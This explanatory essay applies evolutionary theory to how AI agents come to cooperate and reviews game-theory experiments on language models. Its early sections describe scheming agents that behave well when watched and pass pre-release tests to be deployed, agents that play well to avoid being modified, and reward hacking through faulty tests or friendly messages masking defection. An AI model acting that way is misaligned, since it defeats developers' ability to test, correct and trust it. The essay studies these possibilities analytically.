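In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out a "behavioural selection model" of trained agents. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. For example, a pattern might make an agent more likely to cooperate when its partner has just cooperated. A pattern's influence is how the agent's behaviour would change if the pattern were removed.

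The pattern leads to an action, which has consequences, including a reward. Training then strengthens the patterns that contributed to well-rewarded actions. A pattern that gains influence this way may keep it after developers deploy the agent. The model therefore predicts that a trained agent will tend to contain patterns whose effects on behaviour helped preserve them.

Training may strengthen patterns that developers don't want. If a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests its program passes, and some tests are faulty, wrong code that passes them is rewarded more than correct code that fails them. Similarly, if another model judges an agent in the cooperation game and rewards it for sounding cooperative, training could strengthen the pattern of sending friendly messages while defecting.

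In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. The term helps predict behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has anything like a human wish. Any of several motives could make an agent copy its partner throughout training, but they might lead to different moves in a new situation, such as when the partner has just cooperated and both players know the next round is the last.

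| Motive | Why it produces copying in training | What it would probably produce in a known last round |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing reward | Copying brings the most reward | Defection, if that would score higher |
| A long-term aim that requires deployment | High rewards make deployment more likely | Cooperation if developers might be watching, perhaps defection otherwise |
| A bundle of habits | "Return cooperation" and "return defection" fit every training game | Cooperation |
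| Fairness, which the developers intended | Fair treatment meant copying in every training game | Cooperation |

Mallen and Shlegeris call agents with the long-term aim "schemers". If none of the training games had a known last round, all four agents would leave identical records, and the log would give no evidence for one motive over another. Someone who thought habits were three times as likely as reward-seeking before looking at a million such games should think the same afterwards.

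Those odds depend on other considerations. An agent built on a language model may keep much of what it learned from human text, because reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. (In the formula above, nothing changes if *p* is zero.) A single general motive may take up less of the network than a long list of habits. It also works in unfamiliar games, so varied training should favour it. But habits are faster because they require less reasoning. Some researchers argue that scheming is likely because so many long-term aims would produce good behaviour in training. Critics reply that the number of possible aims means little unless we know which ones networks tend to learn. That objection seems sound, since there are also a great many possible combinations of habits.

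Developers also select agents by testing them before release. They might offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that pursues reward would accept, and the developers could retrain or discard it. A schemer might refuse so that it gets released. The test would then remove agents that pursue reward but leave schemers, whose motives are worse.

Mallen later cautioned that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an advanced agent's motives. An agent could notice that it retaliates against partners who defected by accident, conclude that this is pointless and start to forgive them. If it writes that conclusion into a memory it later consults, its own reasoning explains the forgiveness, even if forgiving never earned it a reward. The agent would be doing for itself what the programmer did in the earlier example. Notes in a memory that many agents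 share might also spread by something like cultural selection.

### Confusing rewards with motives

A reward explains why training strengthened a pattern in an agent, but it doesn't establish the agent's motive, because quite different patterns can earn the same reward. If developers reward an agent for cooperating, people may wrongly conclude from this alone that it wants the reward, or that it wants to cooperate. Readers of Trivers make a similar mistake when they assume that helpers must be after the return benefits that made helping advantageous.

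The reverse mistake is to treat a motive as the reason the agent acquired it. If researchers establish that an agent copies its partners because it pursues reward, they have explained how it comes to copy them, but not why it came to pursue reward. The agent may not have had that motive at the start of training. Similarly, people's disposition to punish cheats doesn't explain why they evolved it.

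Once a motive exists, it can help preserve itself. A schemer might predict that low scores would lead its developers to change it, and play well to prevent this. Its aim would then help explain why that aim survived the rest of training. Laland and colleagues describe this kind of feedback in evolution. How the agent first got the aim would still need another explanation.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

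Nesse warns that asking "why" about an organism can wrongly suggest a purpose. With a designed agent, there often is one. Rahwan and colleagues note that algorithms have "a designer with an objective in the background". That designer can add a feature for a situation they expect to arise later.

The designer's objective is also easier to find out. He and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have to work out what a brain region is for, whereas a network's builder specifies what training should achieve. But the objective may reveal little about what the network can do. Builders train language models to predict the next word, and the resulting models can do far more than that description suggests. The objective does help explain some of their behaviour. He and colleagues cite research that treats a language model's attempt to decode a simple cipher as a search for probable words instead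 of a general decoding procedure. An agent built on such a model might similarly return a favour because that is what usually happens next in a story.

Another difference is that training normally works on one network. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, makes many small changes to the network's connections, each in a direction that should improve its score, and nothing reproduces or dies. The Price equation shows that how well this fits the theory of selection depends on what one counts as an individual. If the individuals are whole networks, each step has one ancestor and one descendant, so the covariance term is zero and all the change counts as transmission. A covariance can appear only if one counts the patterns inside the network as competing individuals, as the behavioural selection model in effect does. Those patterns are unusual individuals because they can share connections,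 and a single adjustment may alter many of them.

Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, whereas natural selection shapes an animal's brain indirectly, by favouring genes that guide how the brain grows and learns. In this respect, training resembles a rat learning which partners are helpful at least as much as it resembles the evolution of rats, which supports Rahwan and colleagues' decision to count training as development. The comparison with evolution is still useful for the narrower point that a process can favour a behaviour for its effects without producing anything that aims at those effects.

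Natural selection can still influence AI agents indirectly, through human text. If return benefits helped to shape people's gratitude and anger, they also influenced what people wrote, and language models learn from that writing. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in English, Chinese and Japanese in which rude requests tended to produce worse answers, as though the models had learned the human association between rudeness and failed cooperation. In another study, however, rude requests produced slightly better answers, so the effect isn't stable. If an agent repays favours because people do so in the text it learned from, return benefits could be the ultimate explanation of the human habit and a remote cause of the agent's, even if no earlier version of the agent gained anything by repaying a favour.

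### When copies help each other

Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, all with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the copies help one another, their identical weights are not enough to show that kin selection explains it. Kin selection works by changing how common heritable variants are, and help between identical copies need not do that.

If every agent in a population is a copy of the same model, one agent helping another can't make that model more common, just as favouring one carrier of a gene over another can't spread a gene that everyone already has.

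Suppose half the agents are copies of a helpful model and half are copies of an unhelpful one. Each agent starts with 10 points, and each helpful agent gives up 1 point so that its partner gets 3. If agents work only with their own copies (*r* = 1), the helpful ones finish with 12 points and the unhelpful ones with 10. If the company then makes new copies in proportion to points, kin selection raises the share of helpful agents from 50% to 12/22, or about 55%.

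If partners meet at random, *r* is zero, and the helpful agents average 10.5 points while the unhelpful ones average 11.5, so the unhelpful ones spread. If the company runs 500 copies of each model regardless of score, there is no kin selection, even if the helpful agents work only with their own copies. Saving a copy from shutdown may make no difference either, as long as the company keeps the weights on file and can start another copy at any time.

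How an agent finds its copies is a separate, proximate question. It might recognise them by their writing style. It would then also help an unrelated model that wrote in the same style, much as long-tailed tits help unrelated birds that sound familiar.

Training can produce help between copies without any kin selection. Suppose the developers count a share *s* of the partner's gain towards the helper's own reward. In a single meeting, training then strengthens helping if

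*sb* > *c*.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but the developers chose the value of *s*. They could set it to 1 when the partner is a completely different model and to 0 when the partner is an identical copy. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, training would then favour helping the different model and work against helping the copy.

### Selection among competing agents

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape AI agents and tend to make the most influential ones selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents would differ, developers would base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies would adopt whichever performed best. Hendrycks called behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's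 own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may perform better and attract more users.

Hendrycks considered several mechanisms that explain human cooperation and doubted that most would protect people from such agents. Reciprocity would last only while humans had something to offer in return, and kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another. He had more hope for an artificial conscience, which would block harmful actions from within. His list mixes levels of explanation, as Bshary and Bergmüller criticise others for doing, because a conscience, unlike kin selection, is part of how an individual comes to behave well. Selection would also act on the conscience, making it rarer if companies preferred agents without one, or more common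 if customers and regulators insisted on it.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found the argument so forceful. He asked for a formal model like those in evolutionary biology and economics.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents and change comes in small steps that nobody directs. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict the results. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference.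 They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want, such as docility, and can produce gentle dogs even while competing fiercely with one another.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argued that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so artificial selection serves much the same ends as natural selection.

A small model of the kind Cowen wanted can show where the two sides differ. Suppose an agent that cuts corners attracts 1.1 times as many new users as an honest one, but that users detect and drop a fraction *d* of such agents in each generation. Cutting corners spreads if

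1.1(1 − *d*) > 1,

which means that *d* must be below about 9%. If users catch 5% of the dishonest agents, these grow by 4.5% per generation relative to the honest ones. If users catch 20%, they shrink by 12%. Hendrycks could accept this model and expect *d* to be low, while Boudry and Friederich could accept it and expect *d* to be high. Its value depends on how well people can inspect agents and on whether they want to, and a company that profits from the cut corners may not.

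The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. Selection could make superintelligent agents a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another. In *The Selfish Machine*, a post about the paper, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since addressed the question in their own paper, and that they agree at least in part with Boudry and Friederich.

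The ultimate explanations used in biology would also apply most clearly to feral agents. Whom an agent helped could directly affect which variants left more copies, so kin selection and return benefits could favour helping among feral agents much as they do among starlings.

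## What do experiments reveal about how and why AI agents cooperate?

Experiments have so far revealed more about how AI agents cooperate than about why they came to do so. Researchers can find out what an agent's cooperation depends on by telling it that a game is about to end, or by changing something inside it. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can show when a disposition appeared. Simulated competition can show which dispositions would spread, but only among the agents and under the rules that the researchers chose.

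The agents in these experiments are all language models, and many of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

### A known last round

An agent may cooperate now to keep its partner cooperating later, but it has no such reason in the last round. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, while defecting only in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. An agent that cooperates in a round it knows to be the last is therefore not maximising its points.

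In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompts stated the number of rounds and gave the options neutral names such as J and F. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while nine leading models played only the fixed strategies. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over the ten-round cooperation games. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

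| Model | Games | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

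People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso concludes that the leading Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, whereas the Gemini 3 models cooperate strategically, building trust and then exploiting it. The article likens this contrast to the one between proximate and ultimate explanations.

That analogy seems wrong. "It cooperates because it values cooperation" and "it cooperates because it expects a later return" both describe what makes an agent cooperate, so both are proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation would say why training produced one disposition or the other. Developers might have rewarded one model for fair play and another for high scores, or each model might have learned its disposition from human text. Some advocates of strong reciprocity made a similar mistake when they treated reciprocal altruism as a motive.

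"Strategic" describes Gemini 3 Pro's decision rule fairly well. Across 61 games, it cooperated 33 times in round 9 and never in round 10, so its choices evidently depend on whether another round is coming. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models changed at the same point, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

It is harder to show that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as an end in itself, because it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. It cooperated about 57% of the time in round 10, which is the rate we would expect if it was still copying its partners and about 59% of them had cooperated in round 9 (0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%). That share of cooperative partners is plausible, because many of the fixed strategies copy the other player and Opus itself cooperated in 56%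 of the games in round 9. A habit of returning cooperation would therefore explain the result about as well as a commitment to fairness. Affonso also allows that Claude may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

To test whether an agent acts from habit or fairness, an experimenter could have its partner defect and then say, before the last round, that it was an accident. An agent acting from habit would retaliate, while one acting from fairness would probably forgive.

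Cooperation in the last round doesn't rule out the pursuit of reward either. Points in a game are not the reward a model received in training, just as money in a human experiment is not fitness. If training rewarded considerate answers, a model pursuing reward might give up points to appear considerate.

The averages also combine different games. In one, players harvest a shared resource and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total, so restraint can benefit a player even in the last round. The leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so small differences between the Claude models may be due to chance, but the fall from 54% to zero is much too large for chance to explain.

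Affonso's evidence on why the models differ is weaker. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models to behave well. That is possible, but successive models also differ in size, data and other respects. In some comparisons, the models also faced different opponents. The leading Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time and the cheaper ones about 40%, but only the cheaper ones played uncooperative models such as GPT-5 Nano.

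### Changing an agent from the inside

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers. Researchers can read these numbers partway through, or overwrite some of them and see whether the model's choice changes. This can reveal causes of cooperation that are not visible in the choices alone.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 units of money and had it choose how much to give an anonymous recipient. With no further instructions, it gave 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

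The team used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler "features", and picked out 2,048 features whose values differed consistently between the generous and the selfish prompts. Some of these were most active in benchmark tasks that require multi-step reasoning. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but gave these reasoning features the values they had under the selfish one, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change to a random set of other candidate features of similar size lowered giving by 0.6 points.

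The researchers then combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it in other games, without calling the model generous or selfish. In a trust game, a player decides how much to invest with a partner who may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 2.8% when they pushed the other way. The adjustment hardly changed its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it was not simply making the model choose larger numbers.

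This is good evidence that the features help produce generous choices. They may still have more to do with playing a character than with a standing motive, because the researchers found them by telling the model which character to play. Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of the features linked to feelings promoted negative words such as "hate" and "sad". They suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding states such as guilt than with moral satisfaction. Their intervention gives little support to this idea, since changing the features linked to feelings had little effect on giving.

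A cause of cooperation can also be as narrow as the name of an option. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four open models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the three larger ones (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) always cooperated, while Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. Cooperation among the larger models fell to between 36 and 52% when the researchers renamed the options from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square". In six other social dilemmas with neutral names, it ranged from zero to 39%.

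Much of the cooperation was evidently a response to the words. Tinbergen's team varied the colours and edges of dummy eggshells and similarly learned which cues gulls responded to. Affonso's prompts used neutral letters, so such words can't explain why the Claude models cooperated.

The researchers estimated which option Llama-3-8B would choose if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. Defection was the more likely choice through the first 24. The estimated probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% at the final layer. The researchers could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from zero to 92.5% by fixing the activity along one internal direction at layer 22.

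Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did these interventions only on the smallest model, which rarely cooperates in actual play. When they used new prompts to find the direction again, they got a different one, and fixing the activity along it had much less effect. They also report that the final probabilities inside three of the models match how those models play after reasoning step by step, but their results don't support this. Llama-3-70B had the highest internal probability of cooperation, 82%, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned first. Reasoning can apparently reverse the tendency they measured inside the model.

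Neither experiment explains where the internal causes came from, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the late rise towards cooperation was already present before the model learned to follow instructions. It could therefore come from human text, in which "cooperate" usually has favourable associations.

### Before and after a stage of training

AI developers sometimes release versions of a model from different points in its training, so researchers can compare the model with its earlier versions, which biologists can rarely do with an animal and its ancestors. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models. The base version had learned only to predict text. The fine-tuned version had also learned from demonstrations of good answers, and the aligned version had received further training based on people's preferences or on rewards.

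Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in each of seven games, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40. The middle column shows how much cooperation changed when the agents saw 40 rounds instead of two, averaged over the six games with only two options. The last column shows how often players with the longer history contributed in a public-goods game when each unit contributed returned 0.8 or 0.4 units to every player, including the contributor.

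| Version | Change with 40 visible rounds instead of two | Contributions at a return of 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 59.8%, 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned | −8.1 points | 43.2%, 33.7% |
| Aligned | −10.9 points | 42.2%, 31.4% |

Seeing more history lowered cooperation in all seven fine-tuned and all seven aligned models, but in only two of the base models. So most of the change appeared during fine-tuning, when the models learned from demonstrations. The difference between the fine-tuned and aligned models was small enough to be due to chance.

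Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers like the demonstrations, whether or not such answers would win points in a game. This finding therefore rules out higher reward for defecting after a long history as the main explanation of the change, at least in these models' own training. The change was more likely a side effect of teaching the models to answer questions and follow instructions.

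Liu and colleagues can't say which demonstrations mattered or what changed inside the models. Fine-tuned models might retaliate more, forgive less or attend more closely to the points at stake. The base models contributed almost as often at a return of 0.4 as at 0.8, so their higher cooperation may partly reflect a poor understanding of the game.

Repeated play also magnifies small differences, because each agent's choices become part of the history that the others see. Suppose that two copies of an agent each cooperate with probability *a* after the partner has cooperated and *d* after it has defected. Their cooperation rate *p* settles where

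*p* = *ap* + *d*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *d*/(1 − *a* + *d*).

If *a* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.3, they end up cooperating 86% of the time. If training lowers *d* to 0.1 and changes nothing else, they cooperate 67% of the time. The less forgiving copies treat a cooperative partner almost the same way, but they take longer to recover from each defection.

Liu and colleagues also gave different versions of the models identical records of past play, to separate a model's responses from the history it helped to create. They told the models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the public-goods game, the models contributed almost equally often on average, 73.7% of the time in a last round and 73.2% otherwise. In a resource-sharing game, the chance of another round increased restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 in the fine-tuned ones and 25 in the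 aligned ones. Training seems to have made the models more sensitive to the future in the resource-sharing game, but it did not give them a general rule of cooperating only while the game continues.

Another test with the public-goods game compared last-round decisions with and without a record of past play. In a last round, keeping one's money earns more whatever the others did before. Yet showing the models the record lowered contributions by an average of 16 points in the fine-tuned models and 12 in the aligned ones. The effect varied greatly from model to model. These models were apparently responding to what had already happened rather than to what they could still gain, like the rats that worked better with partners that had freed them.

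A single decision can be misleading about the effects of training. In one-off public-goods decisions, the aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones on average, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less. One-off games with human players have a similar limitation.

Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A late stage that trained it to follow instructions made it cooperate more, but the longer history still lowered its cooperation more than it had in the base version. How much an agent cooperates and how it reacts to a long history may therefore have different origins, even within one model.

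### Selection in a simulated population

Some researchers ignore how agents were trained and ask which ones would spread if they competed. They often use the Moran process, a simple model of selection in a population of fixed size. At each step, one agent produces a copy of itself, and each agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, regardless of payoff. This repeats until only one variant is left.

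Luck matters a great deal in small populations. Suppose that one agent in a population of ten is a new variant. If it earns the same as the others, its chance of taking over is 0.1, because the descendants of one of the ten must eventually replace all the rest and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. If the variant always earns *f* times as much as the others, its numbers are *f* times as likely to rise at each step as to fall. Starting with *i* copies in a population of *n*, its chance of taking over is

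(1 − 1/*f*<sup>*i*</sup>)/(1 − 1/*f*<sup>*n*</sup>).

With a 10% advantage (*f* = 1.1), a single copy in a population of ten has a 0.0909/0.6145, or about 0.148, chance of taking over the population. The better variant still disappears 85% of the time. If it starts with four copies in a population of 12, the same advantage raises its chance of taking over from 33% to 47%. The effect of selection is the difference between how often a variant takes over and its starting share.

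Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied this process to strategies written by two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each style of prompt, they asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and turned these into computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds per match. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a program of that kind at random for each match. They ran the process 100 times for each set of conditions, with a population of 12 agents.

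Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when they made up four or eight of the 12 agents at the start. In the conditions with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the prompts only described the game and asked for a strategy.

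| Model that wrote the strategies | From 4 of 12 | From 4, with mistakes | From 8 of 12 | From 8, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No selection* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after criticising and revising its strategies | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
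| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a real-world scenario | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |

Without mistakes, selection usually worked against aggression. But the models wrote the strategies, and the simulation only determined which ones spread. The neutral strategies are the best evidence of the models' own tendencies. GPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated with one another in 99% of rounds, although nobody had asked for cooperation. Most of the neutral and cooperative programs began by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. The models had presumably learned such strategies in training, since they wrote the programs before the simulation started.

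The payoffs show how these strategies affected the outcome. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, an aggressive GPT-4o agent plays seven other aggressive agents, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones. Its average points per round in these 11 matches add up to

7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37.

A cooperative agent plays eight aggressive agents, one cooperative one and two neutral ones, which gives

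8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38.

Selection therefore favours neither type of agent at the start, and aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their starting share. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 14.5 for an aggressive agent and 24.1 for a cooperative one, mainly because its aggressive programs always defected against one another. Aggressive agents took over in only 12% of those runs. The selection process was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the programs the models had written.

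Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to criticise and revise its own strategies, its aggressive programs became better at earning points, and their rate of takeovers from a majority rose from 12% to 59%. Willis and colleagues had already warned that such revision could make aggression more viable.

Both studies treat mistakes as a danger because they usually made aggressive takeovers more common. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make deliberate aggression harder to recognise. However, much of the increase could come from weaker selection. Mistakes can make the payoffs of the different attitudes more alike, and each attitude's share of takeovers then moves towards its starting share of the population. With mistakes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revised cooperative programs earned only about 0.03 points more per round than its aggressive ones against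 each kind of opponent. Cooperative programs took over in 34% of runs, aggressive ones in 37% and neutral ones in 29%, which is about what chance alone would produce. But selection does seem to have favoured aggressive agents among the Gemini 2.5 Flash strategies based on a real-world scenario, where they took over in 77% of runs when they began with 67% of the population.

None of this explains why the models wrote cooperative strategies in the first place. Willis and colleagues suspect that training in human values inclined the models to cooperate. Liu and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their models cooperated less in repeated games after such training, but those models were much smaller and chose moves instead of writing strategies. The simulated selection also never changed the models. It could only spread one of the three attitudes present at the start, and an attitude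 that died out could not return.

Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between developers but cautions against treating the developer as the cause. Each developer's model coded its own strategies, so a poor result might reflect bad programming. Google's two models also differed considerably from each other. The 500 runs give a precise estimate of how one set of 75 strategies would fare, but the same model might write a rather different set if asked again.
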